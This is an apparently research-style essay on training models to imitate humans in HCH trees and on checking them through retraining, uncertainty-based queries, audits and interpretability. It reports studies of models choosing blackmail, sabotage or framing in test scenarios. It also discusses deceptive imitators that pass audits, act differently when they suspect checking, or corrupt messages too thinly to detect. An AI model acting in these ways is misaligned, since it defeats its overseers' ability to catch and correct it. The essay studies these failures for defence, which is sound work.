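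Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains, but one of their experiments is worrying for anyone who wants to build an imitator from a finished chat assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that the assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model only had to continue the user's message, so the assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the assistant's preferred task, whereas the base model, before assistant training, typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

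In HCH, the model also has to predict what someone else will write. If it started out as a chat assistant, its predictions of the human might lean towards what the assistant would prefer. That could make the imitator refuse some requests that the human would not have recognized as harmful, but the tree's answers would then partly reflect the assistant instead of the person its designers chose.

### Copying the reasons as well as the answers

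If answers alone leave the motive unclear, a team could record the human's reasons too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and put it in invented situations where it could reach the goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took one of these opportunities 22% of the time on average.

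The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations. The assistant behaved well in every one, but the training reduced the rate only to 15%. For the next set, they instructed the assistant, for example, to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They kept only the transcripts where it behaved well, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant resisted the same kind of temptation but gave more thought to why it should. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results.

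The extra instructions may also have changed the assistant's tone, or which of several acceptable actions it chose, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of adding reasons. But the assistant declined to do the harmful thing in both sets, and one set was much more effective at getting the model to decline in new cases, so copying a refusal evidently doesn't always teach a model when to refuse.

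In another set of transcripts, the assistant faced no temptations and gave thoughtful advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (words or fragments of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts about temptation, with a rate of about 1%. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written account of Claude's values, the rate was 19%.

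A model can also behave well on a familiar test without behaving well in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so the training data may not be the only cause. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the name, much as the imitator's refusal in the transit tree depends on a phrase.

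Predicting reasons would make the phrase less useful. Suppose the human explains each of the fifty refusals by saying who would be hurt and how, and that there are 20 equally common explanations. A model that uses only the mention of medical records can do no better than give each explanation equal probability, so its prediction loss is $\ln 20 \approx 3$ nats per refusal, or about 150 nats in all. A model that identifies the harm can avoid most of that loss. If the record contained only the word "refuse", both models could predict it perfectly, and training would not favour the one that identifies the harm.

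However, a model can learn to explain a refusal without using the explanation to decide. It might decide to refuse because it recognises the phrase "medical records", then work out who would be hurt only to write what the human would have written. Putting the reason before the decision in the record helps, because the model can then use the reason when it decides. But the phrase is still in the question, and it predicts the refusal just as well. The imitator also reads its own earlier text, which may contain other cues that predict a refusal without being the reason for it. If the human always begins a refusal with "I'm worried about", the imitator may learn to refuse whenever it has written those words, regardless of the worry that follows.

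The human's stated reasons may also be incomplete. Someone might write that a question invades the owner's privacy when they were actually moved by the memory of a sick relative. An imitator that learned the stated reason perfectly would still answer differently from the human whenever privacy and sympathy favor different answers.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models' explanations are often unfaithful to their decisions, and that the models often fail to follow principles they have stated. It proposes training a model until its explanations and behaviour agree, by changing either one. Changing the explanations produced rules that better predicted which requests the models would refuse. Changing the behaviour made the models follow their stated rules more closely without refusing more requests than they should.

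Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say which features of a question had influenced their answers. They worked out the correct explanations by changing a feature and seeing whether the answer changed. As a model's behaviour shifted during training, the explanations it was learning from went out of date. Yet as long as these old explanations stayed closely enough related to the model's current behaviour, the explanations it gave often fitted that behaviour better than the behaviour it had been taught to describe. So training on imperfect examples can still produce explanations that are about the model itself.

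But an imitator is trained to predict what the human would write, not to report why it refused. When it writes "I won't help, because this would hurt the owner", it is predicting the human's explanation. Suppose it actually refused because of a phrase in the question. If the team trained it to report its own causes, it would have to write "because the question mentions medical records". The human would never have written that, so the honest explanation would make the model a worse imitator. The same sentence can be both a good imitation and a true report only if the model refuses for the human's reason.

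## Ways to check that the imitator still answers as the human would

A team can't tell from a low training loss whether its imitator will keep answering as the human would, but the team can still ask the human. Because the imitator exists to save the human's time, the human can check only a tiny share of its answers, so the team has to choose that share well. The team can also examine the model's internals or give it easier tasks.

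### Retraining on questions from the tree

Many questions in the tree don't resemble the training questions, so the most direct remedy is to have the human answer some tree questions too. The DAgger procedure of Ross and colleagues applies to HCH with little change. The team trains an imitator on the human's recorded answers and runs the imitated tree without acting on its conclusions. The team then samples nodes from the tree and shows the human exactly what each one received, including any replies from the nodes below it. It adds the human's answers to the record and trains the next imitator on everything collected so far. After many rounds, the team keeps the imitator that does best on tree questions set aside for testing.

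Suppose each round sends the human 200 questions, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. If the imitator fails on a type of question that makes up one in 50 questions in the tree, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one. If the type makes up one in 10,000, the chance is only 2%.

One round isn't enough, because the imitator writes the questions and retraining changes what it writes. Suppose the human answers several questions about "cc" by asking what "cc" means. After retraining, the imitator may write "construction cost" in full, but it may also split the problem differently, and the nodes below then receive questions that nobody has checked. Keeping the old questions in the record helps the process settle, because each new batch changes the imitator less. If all the batches are the same size, the tenth is a tenth of the record when it is added, and the hundredth is only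 a hundredth.

Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task's length $T$, at least one of the imitators satisfies

$$\text{average error on its own questions} \;\leq\; \epsilon_N + O(1/T),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the questions from all the rounds. If no available model fits the human well on those questions, more rounds won't help. The last term is also less negligible than it looks, because an error of about 1/364 at each of 364 nodes adds up to about one disagreement per run. A team would need further rounds to reduce it. And the proof assumes a training loss shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

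The sample should include nodes from every level. One researcher objected that if the human always sits at the top of the tree, the imitator gets no further training in the lower tasks, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager. A poor imitator also needs help in early rounds, because its subquestions may be so useless that it learns little from the answers. Ross and colleagues let the expert take some of the actions at first and fewer later. In HCH, people might answer at half the nodes in the first round and a quarter in the second.

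Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models that repair software in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, either a small student model or a larger teacher model acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. Whichever model acted, the student learned from what the teacher would have done. Two students trained this way solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks on a standard test of real software faults, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than with the best rival method. That method also trained students on situations they had reached themselves. Training only on the teacher's own runs did worse than either method.

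This is good evidence that an imitator should practise on situations it creates itself. But Li and colleagues measured how many tasks the students solved, not how closely they matched the teacher. Their teacher was also a model, so it was practical for it to comment on every turn, whereas a human who commented on every node would be doing all the work of the human tree.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger assumes an expert who can judge each situation in isolation and whose answers are reliable, and that neither assumption holds for language-model agents. HCH is a more favourable case because a fresh copy has only its text to go on, so a human given the same text can see the whole situation, and because the human's mistakes are part of what the imitator should reproduce. But the human has to be in the right condition,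 since someone who has already answered forty questions that day may no longer answer as a fresh copy would.

Retraining on sampled questions corrects errors the imitator makes because it doesn't know how the human would answer. It helps much less with a deceptive model, which would give the human's answer to every sampled question and so leave no errors to train on.

### Asking when plausible models of the human disagree

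A random sample wastes most of the human's time on questions the imitator would have answered correctly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator instead passes questions to the human where it is uncertain. Suppose two models of the human both fit the human's past answers. The first gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the second gives each answer 0.5. The imitator uses the lower probability for each answer, so it answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.1. It passes the question to the human with the remaining probability of 0.4. If the two models agreed exactly, the remaining probability would be zero.

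Suppose the second model is right, and the human says "yes" half the time. The imitator says "yes" unaided with probability 0.5, and the human adds half of the remaining 0.4, which brings the total to 0.7. So the combination doesn't reproduce the human's probabilities, but there is a limit to how far it can stray. If $\theta$ is the probability of asking and $H(a)$ is the human's probability of giving answer $a$, then

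$$P(a) \;\leq\; H(a) + \theta H(a) = (1+\theta)\,H(a),$$

provided that one of the candidate models is correct. An answer the human would never give has probability zero.

Over a tree, these factors multiply. If each of 364 nodes makes one move and asks the human with probability at most 1%, any outcome is at most $1.01^{364} \approx 37$ times as likely as in the human tree. A disaster that the human tree would cause once in a billion runs would occur at most 37 times in a billion. The human would have to step in up to 3.6 times per run on average, which would take nearly an hour in total. In a tree of a million nodes, the human would have to step in up to 10,000 times per run on average, and the combined factor would be far too large to give a useful guarantee.

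The full design considers a huge number of candidate models, each with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the human. The imitator takes a candidate seriously if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all the candidates at least as likely, counting itself. If the correct model starts with weight $w$, it stays in this group forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but lets in more candidates, which can then disagree and cause more questions. With $|A|$ possible actions and asking probability $\theta_t$ at step $t$, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that

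$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\leq\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The right-hand side is finite, so the imitator must eventually ask very rarely. But this limit can be enormous. For the simulated travel agent, with all candidates starting at equal weight, it is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the imitator asked only about 487 times. If $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $w$, each extra bit needed to describe the human multiplies the limit by about 16. The formula therefore doesn't give a useful estimate of how many questions a real team would face.

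The proof's limit on the probability of harmful events is similarly loose. If an event's probability with the human answering falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit on its probability with the imitator answering falls less than eightfold. The proof also assumes that nothing reacts differently to an answer because the imitator gave it, so nodes in HCH must not be able to tell whether a reply came from a person or a model.

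The same design could help a team that wants to improve its imitator with reinforcement learning. The usual penalty for straying from an ordinary Bayesian imitator amounts to "don't do anything you know I would never do", which permits simple alien behaviour in a new situation. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues proposed a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which penalises straying from the imitator that asks.

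The mathematics is short. When the correct model is in the group, the cautious imitator $P_c$ never gives an action more probability than the human does. A trained agent $\pi$ therefore diverges from it at least as much as from the human:

$$P_c(a \mid x) \leq H(a \mid x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P_c) \;\geq\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, H).$$

Keeping the agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator keeps it within 10 nats of the human. The first time a question is in Latin, one candidate might predict a normal answer and another a blank page. The imitator gives each answer the lower of the two candidates' probabilities, which is near zero for both answers, so the agent has to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues accept that this may limit how far the agent can exceed human ability.

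Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real person. The obvious approximation is to train several networks separately and ask the human when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which this method made an imitator more robust. Zhang and Cho instead trained a program to predict the imitator's error, and asked the expert when the predicted error passed a threshold.

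Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using a group of networks when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Suppose five networks learn from the same fifty refusals, and all five rely on the phrase "medical records" to decide when to refuse. They will all answer the question about the owner's hospital visits, and because they agree, the human will never see it.

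Yudkowsky objected to any method in which the model influences what the human sees. He argued that if the imitator is an untrusted superintelligence, a team can't let it generate queries that it could use to learn about human behaviour, and that it should learn only from fixed examples. Retraining on tree questions and asking the human when unsure would both break that rule, so a team that shares his worry would have to give up the best remedies for unfamiliar questions.

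### Random audits

An audit is meant to measure how often the imitator fails, not to improve it. A program picks nodes at random from actual runs, and the human reads what each node received and what the imitator answered. The human then has to judge whether the answer was harmful. Counting mismatches wouldn't work, because people don't always repeat their own answers.

Suppose the imitator gives a harmful answer at a rate $h$ per node. The chance that $n$ independent audits find nothing is $(1-h)^n$, and this falls to 5% when

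$$h \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a team finds no failures in $n$ audits, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To keep the chance of harm below 0.1% per run of a 364-node tree, the failure rate per node must be below $0.001/364$, or about 2.7 in a million. Showing this takes about 1.1 million clean audits, which would take one person about 137 working years at 15 minutes each, or nine years at one minute each. If the team finds one failure, it needs about 1.7 million audits to support the same claim. For a tree of a million nodes, the team would need about three billion clean audits.

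Auditing only the final answers seems to take much less work, because 3,000 clean runs would support the same claim, but the auditor would have to recognize a harmful conclusion without checking the work beneath it. That may be possible when the tree recommends poisoning a reservoir, but if it recommends design A because one node underestimated the cost of a tunnel by 5%, the auditor would have to redo much of the work to find the error. The calculation also assumes that auditors never miss a harmful answer. If they catch only half, the team needs twice as many audits, and no number of audits is enough for a kind of harm they can't recognize.

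Even a perfect auditor can miss a failure that depends on a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one question in ten million, 1.1 million audits have about a 10% chance of including it. A failure that rare would seldom matter unless the mix of questions changed. For example, a tree used for transit questions in its first year might later be used to advise on whether to replace the imitator, and questions that were once rare would then appear at hundreds of nodes.

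A model might also behave well only when its input suggests an audit. The team can make this harder by choosing which answers to audit after the model has given them, so that audited questions look like any others. This doesn't help if the model misbehaves only under conditions auditors can't reproduce in advance, such as a future date or a real chance to escape control. Each retraining also produces a different model, so audits of the old one give no statistical guarantee about the new one.

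### Comparing many predictors

A team that can't trust one predictor might train many and use their disagreements to find the bad ones. In an early version of Christiano's idea, as Yudkowsky understood it, a million varied predictors would include at least one whose only goal was to predict faithfully. A program would look for questions on which the predictors differed. The team would then get a real human's answer and eliminate the predictors that had given that answer too little probability.

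Yudkowsky estimated how many human answers it would take to tell a bad predictor from an honest one. In his example, a tree passes around a quadrillion messages and comes to harm if a bad predictor corrupts a billion of them. The bad predictor can do this by corrupting each message with a probability of one in a million, which takes only a millionth of the probability away from ordinary messages. Each ordinary human answer then multiplies its odds against an honest predictor by $1 - 10^{-6}$. After a million answers, the odds have fallen by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and after seven million, by a factor of about 1,000.

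With a million predictors, some bad ones could gain a large lead through lucky bets, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million answers. He suspected that the team might need this many for each bad predictor. He assumed that each answer took a person a day of thought, so 14 million answers would take one person about 38,000 years of daily work.

Christiano's best guess was that a constant number of answers per bad predictor would be enough, under plausible assumptions. He didn't give a method, but called finding one a tricky mathematical problem of a kind researchers are good at. The number could be small if bad predictors had to differ sharply from honest ones on particular questions. If a bad predictor gives an alien answer a probability of one half where an honest predictor gives it almost none, each ordinary human answer to such a question halves the bad predictor's odds, and ten such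 answers cut them by a factor of about 1,000. Yudkowsky's predictor avoids this by spreading its attack so thinly across questions that no single one stands out.

The procedure can also fail when the imitators are imperfect. Suppose an honest predictor has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per answer, and a more capable dishonest one has an excess loss of 0.000001. After about 7,000 human answers, the evidence favours the dishonest predictor by about 1,000 to 1, and the procedure eliminates the honest one. Yudkowsky saw no way to make the comparison work for imperfect imitations. Christiano thought this was probably another mathematical problem that would turn out to be either impossible or much easier than the rest of alignment.

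They agreed that running a million predictors for every answer would be far too slow. Christiano had thought of ways to represent a large group of predictors inside one model, but he was already pessimistic about this approach, partly because a million might not be enough. He had more hope for understanding and verifying a single model.

### Looking at how the imitator reached its answer

A human who checks an answer has less information than the model that produced it. Suppose a node estimates that the tunnel will cost 412 million. The human might have written 412 or 430, and both look reasonable. If the model chose the lower figure to steer the city towards the tunnel, the checker can't tell that from the number. Arbital's *Informed oversight* makes the general point that an overseer who rewards an agent may be unable to evaluate its action as well as the agent can, even if the overseer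 is smarter. One remedy, described in *informed oversight*, is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes as well, but the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent thinks.

In Christiano's plan for informed oversight, the overseer of each new model is a tree of trusted models built from an earlier one. The weak point is the start of the chain, because a hidden objective in the earlier model could affect every node of the tree.

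Tools for reading a model's internal activity have improved quickly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from only that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. An HCH team would want to know that about its imitator. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful ones, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods.

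Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Such a tool might show whether a refusal in the transit tree comes from a thought about harm to the owner or only from the words "medical records".

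Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering models to solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text now contribute to Anthropic's production monitors. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

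These tools matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. An imitator with that ability could write the notes the human would write while reaching its answer through different, unwritten reasoning. Reading its internal states might reveal this, but with present tools, failing to find hidden reasoning is only weak evidence that there is none.

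### Searching for the worst case

Christiano distinguishes benign failures, in which a model is merely incompetent, from malign ones, in which it uses its intelligence to do harm. He wants a guarantee only against malign failures. An imitator that often misunderstands tunnels would meet this standard, but one that deliberately misleads the city even once would not.

In adversarial training, an attacker looks for a question that makes the imitator fail malignly. The developers add the right answer to the training data, and the attacker searches again. To illustrate the method's limit, Christiano supposes that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year's search would then find 24 failures, and a second year would find only one more. A large tree run for many users may put far more questions to the imitator than the attacker did.

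*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tested the approach on a filter meant to reject story continuations in which someone gets injured. People used a tool to help them try to get such continuations past the filter, and the researchers trained the filter on what they found. They also found that they could set the filter very conservatively for this task. An HCH team could do the same with its nodes, since rejecting some good answers would make the system less capable but not less safe. But an injury in a story is far easier to recognize than an answer that serves a goal the human doesn't have.

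*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by Hubinger, addresses the same worry that a model may do well in training but behave unacceptably on some later input. Christiano suggests making the attacker's job easier by also allowing attacks that aren't actual questions. For example, suppose the imitator would misbehave if it believed that nobody would ever check its answer. Instead of writing a question that creates this belief, the attacker could set the corresponding internal state directly and see what the model does. If the model still behaves well, any question that would put it in that state is safe too. However, the attacker may find failures that no real question could cause, and training them away may make the model less capable.

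Verification would replace the search with a proof that no question leads to a malign answer. The proof needs a precise definition of "malign", which nobody can write for an open-ended subquestion. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the standard and proving that the fast imitator never does anything the slow model would classify as catastrophic. The slow model can use a lot of compute because it doesn't have to run in the tree. But the team then has to establish that the slow model is trustworthy. A critic added that a proof might need to run the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano thought the overhead could be modest if the imitator could easily satisfy the property being proved.

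Christiano is more hopeful about finding malign failures than benign ones by looking inside a model. A part of a network that never does anything during training can't become intelligent, so if the imitator is capable of a clever deception, the parts responsible must already do something on training questions, and the team can look for them there. The team must be careful about training against what it finds, because repeated corrections could remove only the failures its tools can detect. If Christiano saw one potentially catastrophic failure and had any doubt about his methods, he would treat it as a near miss and rework the project.

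### Smaller tasks, with people above them

A team can also use the imitator for only part of the tree. If models fill only the 243 leaves of the 364-node tree, people write the questions the models receive, so those questions should look more like the training questions.

Far fewer audits may be enough in this tree, mainly because someone reads the leaves' answers. Even with harm possible at only 243 nodes instead of 364, keeping the total risk below 0.1% takes about 729,000 clean audits. If the people above the leaves catch nine harmful answers in ten, the number falls to about 73,000. They will catch an offer to blackmail the landowner more often than a cost estimate that is slightly too low. The team can help them by allowing each leaf to answer only with a number or a choice from a fixed list. This prevents a leaf from writing a persuasive speech, but also from giving an unexpected warning.

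Each run takes 30 hours of human work, and smaller leaf tasks would increase that time. If each leaf's question splits into three easier ones, the tree has 729 leaves, and people must fill all 364 nodes above them, which takes 91 hours. Smaller questions also carry less context, so the human and the imitator are both more likely to miss a harmful purpose.

A compromise that takes less human work is to keep people only in the top three levels, which requires 13 people and a little over three hours. They read the 27 answers that reach them directly, but nobody reads the models' other 324 answers. A bad split lower down could affect a whole branch before a person sees any result.

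Christiano thought the first stage of amplification might be the best stage to limit strictly. A team could start with a narrow range of questions and a weaker model, for which worst-case guarantees are more feasible, or even replace the human with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules. Yudkowsky doubted that such a limited start could lead to much, and he wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for a single day, would ever invent the wheel.
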